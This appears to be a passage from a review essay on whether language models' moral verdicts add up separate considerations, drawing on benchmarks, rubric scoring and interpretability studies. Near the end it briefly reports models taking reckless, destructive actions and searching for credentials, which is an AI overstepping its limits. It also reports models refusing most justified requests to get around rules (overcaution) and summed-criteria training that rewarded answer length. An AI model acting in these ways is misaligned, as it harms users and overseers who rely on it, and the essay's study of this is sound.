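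People also bring their own assumptions to moral dilemmas. Greene and colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief, excluded the 31 who said they couldn't, and asked the rest what would probably happen if someone really tried the plan. People who expected a worse result than the dilemma described rated the act as less acceptable. Participants may have made up these expectations afterwards to justify their ratings, but the result suggests that some were considering features that weren't in the description.

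A forced choice reveals even less about wrongness, because participants who think both options are wrong cannot say so. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) nevertheless used 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* to build a system that could choose on society's behalf. It learns an additive rule for each voter, combines these into one rule and picks the option with the highest score. The researchers chose addition for simplicity and say more complex rules could replace it.

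Their paper also describes Freedman and colleagues' study of kidney exchange, in which the decisions are real even if the survey questions are simplified. 289 online workers compared eight types of patient. The researchers gave each type a weight and used the weights to choose between plans that would match equally many patients with donors. Because each type has its own weight, the method doesn't assume that the effects of a patient's characteristics can be added together. But the weights don't cover a patient who fits none of the eight types, or a fact that the descriptions left out.

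Noothigattu and colleagues also object that the weights measure how often people prefer one type of patient to another, not how much more valuable it is to treat that type. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but that doesn't mean saving the young patient is worth nine times as much. Most people might think age matters only slightly and still choose the younger patient almost every time.

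Records of real decisions would avoid some of these problems, but they reveal interactions poorly. In real cases, features tend to occur together, and Birnbaum points out that a seriously mistaken model can fit well if the combinations that would expose it are missing. Any three of the four blade scenes fit an additive rule exactly. If a hospital's records contained only surgical patients and people who had never been cut, the rule would fit every case perfectly and give cutting a contribution of −10, as though cutting people were always good.

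## How language models combine considerations in their verdicts

Researchers can ask a language model about any combination of features, not only those found in real cases. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build Moral Composition Arena, a benchmark that measures how a model judges single acts and then how it judges people who have done two of them.

The benchmark has 229 acts, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich or throwing a cat across the room. A language model labelled each act as an extreme wrong, a minor wrong, neutral, a minor virtue or an extreme virtue. Its labels matched the median label from three human annotators 90% of the time. The researchers then chose 20 acts, one at each non-neutral level in five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), and paired acts from different areas to make 160 profiles of people. In May 2026, ten models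 from nine companies made 29,134 choices, each about which of two people was morally better.

### Elo ratings for acts and people

The researchers turned the choices into scores with Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. Every act starts at 1000. When acts with ratings R₁ and R₂ meet, the formula gives the first act this chance of winning:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

If the first act wins, it gains 32 × (1 − p) points, where p is its predicted chance of winning, and the other act loses the same number. Two acts rated 1000 each have a 0.5 chance of winning, so the winner moves to 1016 and the loser to 984. If the same act won a rematch, it would gain only about 14.5 points, because its higher rating would have raised its predicted chance of winning. The profiles also start at 1000 and get separate ratings in the same way, based on 15 comparisons per profile for each model.

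If a model adds up a person's deeds, its rating of a profile should rise by one point for each extra point in the sum of the profile's two act ratings. Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's ratings of the 160 profiles. Averaged across models, a profile's rating rose by only 0.862 points for each extra point in the sum.

The Elo procedure might itself flatten the line. To test this, the researchers simulated a judge that always chose the profile with the higher sum, and the procedure recovered a slope of 0.973. Most of the shortfall therefore remains unexplained, but it is weak evidence against addition. Real models, unlike the simulated judge, can be inconsistent, and inconsistent choices between profiles pull their ratings closer together.

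Comparing profiles with nearly equal sums is more informative. Suppose person A pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning vehicle, and once had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. Person B gave a homeless person a spare sandwich and enforced a rule. The table gives the average ratings for all profiles of each kind.

| | Extreme virtue and minor wrong (A) | Two minor virtues (B) |
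|---|---|---|
| Sum of the act ratings | 2119.0 | 2120.1 |
| Rating of the profile | 1098.4 | 1063.4 |

The sums differ by 1.1 points, so the fitted line puts A about 0.9 points behind B. But A's group was 35 points ahead on average, and ahead in every model. By the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means a 55% chance of winning a single comparison. The models' real preference is probably stronger than that, since ratings can't spread far in 15 comparisons.

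As Birnbaum's warning would suggest, the sums can still explain 73% of the variation in profile ratings, because the profiles range from people with two extreme wrongs to people with two extreme virtues. The 35-point gap is between two groups that together contain 30 profiles, so it hardly affects the overall fit. The remaining 27% isn't all noise, since profiles that one model rated above its fitted line tended to be above the line for other models too, with an average correlation of 0.565.

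The models might still be adding, but with different values for the acts. Suppose the Elo ratings imply values of −1 for a minor wrong, 1 for a minor virtue and 3 for an extreme virtue, so that A and B both total 2. If the model actually values the extreme virtue at 5, A totals 4 while B still totals 2, and an additive rule favours A. The result therefore shows that summing the acts' Elo ratings doesn't predict the models' verdicts, which is a narrower claim than that the models don't add. Birnbaum's test for parallel lines would be a better way to check whether they add, and the existing data would allow it, because each pair of moral areas supplies all 16 combinations of four acts with four others.

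Zhang and colleagues tested 25 people. When one profile had a much higher sum, these people chose the profile that the models rated higher in 114 of 125 cases (91%). On the five comparisons that divided people, they did so in 78 of 125 cases (62%), which is not reliably different from an even split. The models all agreed on those five, but this may exaggerate the difference between people and models, because a model's rating pools many choices while each person chose only once per comparison. In every comparison, most people chose the profile that the models rated higher.

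To test for context reversal, researchers have to keep an act the same and change its circumstances. Combining two acts by one person does not test whether a circumstance changes what one act means, since a rescue is still a rescue if the rescuer once drank at work. A model could judge people by simply adding up their deeds and still recognise that a cut is an assault in the street and treatment in the operating theatre, or it could combine deeds in a complicated way and miss that difference.

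### The same act in different circumstances

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing, and taking part in an illegal protest. About 17 people chose "blame", "neutral" or "support" for each scenario. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night; 59% supported the shooting, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him.

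The researchers used these answers to train COMETH, a system that predicts how people will judge an act from its circumstances. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main act, such as "shoots stranger", and a program groups scenarios with similar acts.
2. For each act, the program clusters scenarios that divided people in similar ways. It measures the gap between a scenario and a cluster as Σ p log(p/q), where p is the share of people who gave each answer to the scenario and q is the share in the cluster. The farmer's scenario is about 0.06 from a cluster with 59% support, 33% neutral and 8% blame. This is below the limit of 0.12, so the scenario joins that cluster. A scenario too far from every cluster starts a new one, and the program merges clusters that become similar.
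3. A language model lists five circumstances typical of each cluster, without using moral words, and marks which ones are present in each scenario. For shootings, they include "armed attacker" and "late at night".
4. The program learns a weight for each circumstance and uses the weights to find the cluster that a new scenario fits best. Its prediction is the most common judgment in that cluster.

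COMETH is a finite rule that learns separate features and weights for each act, so consent can matter in judging euthanasia without having a fixed value across all acts. Because its designers built in this interaction between act and circumstance, its success can show that such a rule predicts judgments well, but not that people follow one.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, while the same language models matched it in about 30% when asked directly. Part of this gap is due to format, because Llama 8B, one of the three models, failed to give a permitted answer between 20% and 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. Qwen 80B always gave a permitted answer, so it allows a fairer comparison. The ranges below cover the different prompts.

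| Act | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |
| Average | 44–46% | 57–63% |

COMETH did much better than the plain model on killing and stealing but worse on lying and protest. It had also learned from human judgments of other scenarios about the same act, which the plain model never saw, so its gains may come from this extra data rather than from splitting cases into features.

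Another reason for caution is that the language model chose the features after reading the scenarios already sorted by human judgment. Some of its features for stealing, such as "laptops to sell" and "water from enemies", come close to describing a single scenario. A list like this can predict judgments without identifying what matters morally. Whether a short list predicts moral judgment also depends heavily on who writes it. When the researchers used features they had written themselves, COMETH matched the majority on 94% of the protest scenarios but only 44% of those about killing to protect.

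### Exceptions to moral rules

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one of the two options breaks a moral rule. They changed one circumstance at a time by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing someone's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

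People's answers also shifted in a survey of 132 respondents on 20 of the dilemmas. The close relationship had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by the suffering (10.5) and the benefit (8.3), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefit. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people changed theirs. Testing one version of each case is therefore a poor test of whether a model handles circumstances as people do.

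These shifts don't show that the circumstances interact with each other or with the dilemma. If "it is your own child" added ten points to the case for breaking any rule, simple addition would account for the shift. Researchers could test for an interaction by adding two circumstances separately and then together, or by checking whether one circumstance pushes verdicts in opposite directions in different dilemmas. Averaging across dilemmas would hide such a reversal.

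Models also respond to context that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a story from a different perspective reversed 21% to 27% of verdicts. Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant material to moral dilemmas shifted judgments by more than 30% in another study, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). So if a model's verdict changes when the context does, that doesn't by itself show that the model has understood the context.

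The opposite failure is to notice a relevant circumstance and not act on it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, wrote 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In most of them there was a good reason not to follow the rule, such as that it discriminated against families, came from an illegitimate authority, or was sound but allowed for an exception in the user's situation. The 18 versions of current models they tested refused to help with 75.4% of these requests, although they discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases.

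In Dancy's terms, the models often recognised a disabler, but the rule kept its force. The refusal rate doesn't show that the disabler had no effect, since models may refuse even more often when a rule is just. A refusal is also not quite a moral verdict, because a model might judge that breaking the rule is justified and still decline to help. Even so, a model's explanation may mention the right circumstance even if that circumstance didn't affect its decision. Finding out what did may require looking inside the model.

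### Separate criteria or one overall judgment

Researchers also use language models to judge the quality of moral reasoning. The model can score separate criteria, which a program then adds up, or it can give one overall judgment. Adding up the scores assumes that good reasoning can be broken down into parts, much as an additive rule assumes that right and wrong can be.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest test of this kind, with 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, or from −1 to −3 if it describes a fault. Scores run from 0 (every fault and no merits) to 100 (every merit and no faults). On average, the reasoning models tested avoided harmful advice about 80% of the time but met fewer than half of the criteria for explaining how different considerations bear on one another.

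A sum of this kind can rank responses badly. Suppose someone asks whether to keep a promise they made because the other person threatened them. One criterion, with a weight of 3, is recognizing that the threat may cancel the obligation. Three easier criteria, each with a weight of 2, are naming the people affected, setting out the options and describing the harm of breaking promises. A response that meets only the three easier criteria scores 6 out of 9, while a response that recognizes the effect of the threat and meets one easier criterion scores 5, even though only the second response identifies the central issue.

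*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this problem in systems that train models on summed criteria. It groups some criteria so that a response gets credit for them only if it meets them all. In the example, a response could get credit for describing the harm of breaking promises only if it also mentioned the threat. Each group is a compound feature, so the total is still a sum, but the criteria no longer have to be independent.

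Poorly written criteria can also distort a sum. Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the *MoReBench* criteria are too specific, or combine several demands in one. They had one language model rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms and another check the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 89.5, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models in early 2026, scored 90.2.

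This suggests that the original scores understated how many relevant considerations models can identify. It is weaker evidence that models weigh considerations well. Some of the demanding criteria required a response to identify a consideration and explain how it affected the rest of the reasoning. Splitting or loosening such a criterion makes it easier to score, but may remove the need for that explanation. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that this kind of scoring can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

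Presenting only the relevant facts makes the task easier too. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) scored five parts of moral competence separately, including identifying relevant features, weighing them and reaching a coherent judgment. Models generally did better than non-expert people on the standard short cases. The researchers argue that these results may greatly overestimate the models' moral competence, because such cases leave out the irrelevant information that people normally have to sort through.

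### Comparisons with human experts

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring by criteria with overall judgment, though in law rather than ethics. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three levels of quality. 51 lawyers scored documents against a list of criteria for some tasks and chose the better of two documents for others. The ranking from the overall choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the ranking from the summed scores. Overall choices also took less than half the time.

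The gap was much smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers favoured the better document in 66.9% of direct comparisons, while the summed scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time. About three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion were ties, so the criteria often missed what distinguished the documents. Adding up the scores could also cancel out real differences. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, better documents earned more points but also more penalties, and removing the penalties greatly improved its ranking of the documents.

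The study doesn't show that summing alone caused the difference. The lawyers who made overall judgments saw two documents side by side, while those using criteria scored each one separately, and people may find comparisons easier. Better documents were also usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance in direct comparisons was associated with length.

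Summing scores on separate criteria can itself reward length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a medical model trained on summed criteria with one trained on a single overall score, using the same criteria for both. On a test of professional medical questions, the summed-criteria model scored 68.3 and the overall-score model scored 64.1. Training on the sum had also made the answers about twice as long, and after an adjustment for length, the summed-criteria model scored lower, at 44.6 against 53.5. One explanation is that each extra criterion an answer meets adds to the sum, whereas an overall score stops rising when further points no longer improve the answer as a whole.

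Separate criteria do make scoring more consistent. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), which measures the values that AI agents act on, a model and human psychologists gave exactly the same score to 91.8% of 1,080 items. *PRBench* (2025) found that several models agreed with experts on individual criteria roughly as well as two experts agreed with each other. Scoring criteria one at a time may also prevent a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives this as a reason for using separate judgments.

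The advantage of judging criteria separately depends on the criterion. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared model judges with people. The models agreed with people 78% to 84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. The best model agreed with people's overall preference 75.3% of the time, so an overall judgment matched people's more often than some of the separate ones did. Moral criteria such as "weighs the competing duties fairly" are probably more like clarity than like a list of requirements.

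*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.9 when one criterion is met and 0.1 when it isn't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 for a second criterion. If the scores are added with equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the total by 0.8, while meeting the second raises it by only 0.2.

Scores can also be consistent but wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of criteria made model judges agree more with one another, but no more with people. If a list of criteria leaves out a circumstance that would reverse the verdict, every judge who follows the list can make the same mistake.

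## What has been found inside language models that make moral judgments

A language model turns each word or part of a word in its prompt into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and changes this list layer by layer. It calculates the next word from the final list for the last position in the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. Researchers can record and change all these numbers to test what a verdict depends on without relying on the model's own explanation. They use three main tools.

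A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labelled texts, such as moral and neutral sentences. Its weights form a direction, and the total measures how far a text's hidden state lies in that direction.

Sparse autoencoders describe the hidden state using a learned dictionary. Its entries are also usually called features, but they are patterns inside the model, not elements of a case. Nobody chooses them in advance, so they have to be labelled afterwards. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the usual method is to show a language model texts in which an entry is strongly active and texts in which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. They also describe a test on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers using dictionary entries did no better than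 those using the hidden state directly. They argue that the dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for.

Activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another, uses a minimal pair. Suppose a model scores "mocking a crying child" at −0.4 and "comforting a crying child" at 0.5. Researchers run the first phrase again, but replace the output of one attention head with that head's output from the second phrase. If the score rises to −0.3, the head has an effect of 0.1 on this pair.

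These tools can support three claims about a model. Information is readable if a probe can extract it from the hidden state. A component is causal if changing its activity changes the verdict. For example, a probe could detect that a prompt is in French even if the language had no effect on the verdict. The verdict is additive in its components if their separate effects sum to their joint effect.

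### The same attention heads for morals and manners

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, published in November 2026, Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini tested whether language models have separate machinery for moral judgment. They studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In each model they had already located ten attention heads that had a much larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones. All the moral prompts ended in "is morally", so the heads might have been responding to moral content, to any judgment based on a norm, or just to the word "morally".

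To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote new pairs of phrases. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of them, and 227 passed the researchers' test of agreement.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example of the better version | Example of the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Judged by another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence) | 107 | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
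| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |

The researchers gave the models each phrase twice, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone. The score was the probability that the next word would be one of 14 favourable words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability that it would be one of 14 unfavourable words. The researchers copied the output of each attention head, one at a time, and calculated its share of the total effect on each pair.

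The located heads' share was no larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, as it would have been if they responded to moral content. The ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads weren't responding only to that word either, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

This fits the view that the heads are used in judgments by any norm, but their role seems to be wider. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and there is no conduct to judge. When the word "morally" was left out, the located heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

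The researchers also removed the heads' contribution by replacing their output with its average. They tested this on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the located heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for the two groups by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. This is good evidence that the heads help cause the verdicts, especially because the researchers didn't write the scenarios.

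The evidence is weaker when the model has to choose between two phrases labelled A and B. Only about half of the models were damaged more by removing the located heads than by removing any of the random sets of heads. Some models may therefore partly use a different mechanism to choose the better option.

The models can still distinguish moral matters from other matters. Their top completion of "is a matter of" matched the human raters' category for 81% to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% for guessing. A linear classifier could also identify the category from the output of the located heads with 83% accuracy. But it was just as accurate with the output of ten random heads, so the category can be read from many heads, including ones that matter much less to the verdict.

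To test whether classifying something as a moral matter affects the verdict, the researchers removed the direction associated with moral words from the hidden state of one layer. In seven of the eight models tested, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by 2% to 11%, and the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. This classification seems to affect these models' verdicts, but only slightly.

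### Autoencoder features that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also searched 14 autoencoder dictionaries for features more sensitive to differences between moral phrases than between neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each. To check what these features responded to, they swapped the last words of the prompts. The table shows the average activity of 91 such features in a model with a billion parameters.

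| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in "typically" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Changing the prompt's last word affected the features' activation far more than changing its content, and the new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries. When the prompt ended in "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without that word, the features barely activated, even for moral phrases. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as strongly as "morally", and "socially" about half as strongly.

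If a developer labelled one of these features "moral", the label could easily mislead a reviewer. The feature would be active for a sentence about the harvest that ended in "morally", and almost inactive for a description of cruelty that didn't contain the word. The usual labelling method, in which a language model looks at the texts that activate the feature most strongly, might not catch the problem. Most texts containing "morally" really are about morality, so the model would probably suggest the same label.

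A reviewer could also miss what changed the verdict because the dictionary doesn't contain it. The dictionaries captured each prompt fairly well, but not the difference between the two versions of a pair. On the original pairs, their median R² for this difference was 0.04.

Better controls also changed the researchers' conclusions about the heads. The researchers first compared the moral pairs with neutral pairs about subjects such as the weather in Paris, which ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had different answer words. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When the researchers instead used pairs about other norms that, like the moral pairs, ended in "is morally" and had the same answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03. Researchers who compare two sets of minimal pairs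 have to control for differences between the sets as well as within each pair.

The researchers also had to test the heads on fresh pairs, because heads selected for their large effects on moral pairs will tend to favour those pairs partly by chance. In a further check, they selected heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with pairs about other norms. When the prompt included the word "morally" and two introductory sentences, neither set of heads favoured its own category more than the other set did.

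Some dictionary features seem to follow moral content. When the prompt included "morally", 12 of the 14 dictionaries had more features that separated moral pairs from other norms than features that separated those norms from one another. Without the word, only three did. In a few small models, removing such features lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5% to 10%, even on pairs the researchers hadn't used to select the features.

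### Whether a dilemma is more than its components

A model could represent a moral dilemma by combining its representations of the conflicting values, or it could represent the conflict in some new way. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests which of these happens in three OLMo models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. It uses six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of people's moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

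For each of six categories, a linear probe learned a direction that distinguishes moral sentences from matched neutral ones, using 32 pairs. The six directions were somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.26, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. The directions for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average cosine of 0.013. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could be emotional content, since the study had no matched set of emotional sentences about other subjects.

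The six categories form 15 possible conflicts, and the study used 20 short dilemmas for each. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. The study trained another set of probes to distinguish the dilemmas from neutral sentences, with 16 training pairs and about four test items for each conflict. Their accuracy averaged 94.2%, but that figure uses the best of 16 layers for each conflict, so it shows little more than that the dilemmas are easy to recognise.

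In the smallest model, the two categories that made up a dilemma explained an average of 0.118 of its direction, again taking the best layer for each dilemma. Unrelated pairs of categories explained 0.044. For example, suppose that care and authority are at right angles, and that a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.243 along each and 0.939 along something else. Care and authority then explain 0.243² + 0.243² = 0.118 of the direction.

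The difference between 0.118 and 0.044 is good evidence that the dilemma directions contain something from their components. The difference appears at every layer and in all three models. Dilemmas that shared a category also had more similar directions than those that didn't. At the layer where this difference was largest, the average cosines were 0.273 and 0.196, respectively.

Reblitz-Richardson also concludes that most of a dilemma's representation is specific to the conflict, since about 88% of it lies outside the two components. This doesn't follow, because the share inside the components could be far below 1 even if the model represented the dilemma entirely through them. Each dilemma probe estimated 2,049 numbers from 32 sentences. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular to any two given directions, so they lower the share. For example, if the estimated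 dilemma direction had a cosine of 0.7 with the true one, and the estimated component directions had cosines of 0.8 with theirs, a dilemma that consisted entirely of its components would get a share of about 0.7² × 0.8² = 0.31.

The study checked the directions by resampling the training sentences, and nearly all the dilemma directions kept an average cosine above 0.7 with their original estimates. But resampling reuses the same 16 pairs, so it can't show how much the directions would change with new dilemmas.

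Two other comparisons in the study suggest that the errors are large. A simpler method, applied to the same sentences, produced directions for the six categories that had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.72 with the probes' directions. By the measure used for dilemmas, "care" estimated in one way would explain only about half of "care" estimated in the other. Directions estimated from an independent set of moral scenarios had cosines of just 0.07 to 0.21 with the directions for the same categories from the original sentences. For care, the cosine was 0.19, a share of 0.19² ≈ 0.04. The independent set had only five scenarios per category, so this is an extreme case, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that 96% of care is something other than care.

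The style of the texts may also explain much of the remainder. The sentences for single categories were plain statements, while the dilemmas were short narratives. Reblitz-Richardson thinks this probably accounts for part of the difference, and found that dilemmas grouped with their related categories once the analysis kept only the moral directions. A better control would be stories in the same style in which the two values agree, such as one where a nurse relieves a patient's pain by following protocol. Without that control, the study can't separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the writing style.

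The probes distinguish dilemmas from neutral text but don't predict a verdict, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't show how the models weigh care against authority. A model could have a special representation of a conflict and still resolve it by adding up the considerations on each side.

### Steering models towards a moral concern

Researchers can test whether a direction is causal by adding it to the hidden state, which they call steering. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used five of the same categories, leaving out liberty, and wrote or collected roughly 200 scenarios for each. For comparison, they used about 200 violations of social norms, such as breaches of convention. The direction for care, for example, was the average hidden state for care scenarios minus the average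 for the comparison scenarios.

They first tested whether the directions could identify moral concerns in Reddit posts that people had labelled. The directions could, but not very well. In the base model with the clearest separation, at the layers where it was largest, a randomly chosen post about a moral concern scored higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

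The researchers then steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. They added or subtracted each direction, scaled to at most 20% of the hidden state's usual size. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, adding the direction raised the score for that category and subtracting it lowered the score, and the change was roughly linear in the amount added or subtracted. The effect was modest in some models. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering changed the scores by roughly 0.3 points.

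Steering with autoencoder features also worked. For each category, Yu and colleagues combined the ten features whose directions were most similar to the category's direction. Steering with this combination had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. This shows that some autoencoder features can change a model's answers, even though many features that look moral respond only to a particular word.

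These results are compatible with the finding that moral and other judgments use the same heads, because a direction can separate moral scenarios from breaches of convention without determining whether a verdict is favourable. Liga and colleagues found this when they steered their models. Steering along a direction that separated good from bad conduct under non-moral norms also made moral verdicts more favourable in all 14 models. Steering along the direction that separated moral phrases from those about other norms made the models more likely to call something a moral matter, but it lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase.

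The questionnaire measures which concerns a model endorses in general, so steering shows only that the directions affect the model's stated values, not that they cause its verdict on a particular act.

### Evidence from larger models

AI laboratories have published related findings about much larger models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they began. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then calculated a direction for each emotion from the model's hidden states on those stories.

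They checked that the emotion directions weren't just responding to particular words. In one test, they changed only the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller, and activity along those directions changed as the dose became dangerous. The features that respond to the word "morally" would have failed this kind of test.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo ratings. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" direction (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile"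 lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, these changes would turn an even chance of being chosen over another activity into about 77% and 15%, respectively.

This is strong evidence that directions in a large model can be both readable and causal. However, the model was choosing what it would prefer to do, not judging whether an act was wrong.

Models do not always avoid actions that they represent as wrong. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A reviewer who could read this activity might detect the problem.

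A feature's label may not even show whether the feature makes the behaviour it names more or less likely. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on the "dual role" of features for transgressive actions. According to a summary of the card, besthub.dev's *Inside Claude Mythos*, strengthening a feature labelled as unsafe and risky code made the model call the task unsafe and refuse it, while suppressing the feature let it go on searching for credentials. If this is right, switching off the feature to make the model safer would have made it more dangerous. Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports a similarly surprising result for emotions, with steering towards positive emotions increasing destructive actions and steering towards negative ones reducing them.

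A feature's effect on behaviour may depend more on what it connects to than on when it is active. A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it can steer behaviour.

Researchers also find moral information at different layers in different models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its probes worked best at layer 63 in the Llama model and layer 17 in the Qwen model, and took its steering directions from those layers.

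### Whether the parts add up

These studies could decode moral categories from the activations of every model they probed, and they found that some attention heads and directions causally affect the model's output. None of the studies shows that a verdict is the sum of separate contributions from such components.

The success of linear probes doesn't show that moral verdicts are sums of separate features, because the numbers a probe adds up from the hidden state can already stand for combinations of features. In the blade example, suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 when there is cutting, and another is 1 when there is cutting during surgery. A probe with weights of 10 and −20 gives the correct score for all four scenes, although the verdict isn't additive in cutting and surgery. If a probe can read the verdict from a late layer, the model may have already combined the features by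 then.

The heads' shares don't add up to a verdict either. Liga and colleagues warn that the effects of single heads, which they measured one at a time, need not sum to the effect of all the heads together. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and copying either one is enough to raise the score by 0.2:

| | Head B unchanged | Head B copied |
|---|---|---|
| Head A unchanged | 0 | 0.2 |
| Head A copied | 0.2 | 0.2 |

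The separate effects sum to 0.4, but the joint effect is 0.2, so the interaction contrast is −0.2. In another model, the score might change only when researchers copy both heads, so they would find no effect by copying one at a time. The located heads also act mostly through later components. Their direct contribution to the answer accounts for a median of only 2.2% of the difference between favourable and unfavourable words, and later layers could combine their output with other information.

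The straight-line responses to steering are also weak evidence that the effects of different moral categories add together. Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, and Yu and colleagues chose the layer for each category partly because the response there was close to a straight line. A better test would be to steer towards care and authority separately, then towards both at once, and check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects.

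Liga and colleagues came closest to testing for an interaction, using 23 sets of four phrases. In one set, someone drives off with or without fastening a seatbelt, which is either their own or their child's. If leaving a seatbelt unfastened made a fixed contribution to the verdict, it would lower the score equally in both cases. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, it lowered the score more when the risk fell on someone else, and it never lowered the score less. This is an interaction, but the effect never reverses, so it could come from the scale of the scores. The researchers also removed neurons they had selected for separating moral pairs from other norms. This weakened both kinds of verdict by about the same amount, so these neurons don't explain the interaction.

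The same design would be more informative with a circumstance that reverses the verdict, as surgery does for cutting someone. Researchers could look for components that carry the information that a scene is surgery, and copy their activity into the model's processing of the street scene. If the verdict on the cut changed from bad to good, while the verdict on the same street without a cut stayed the same, that would be good evidence of how one feature changes another's effect on the model's verdict.

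## Images whose moral meaning depends on context

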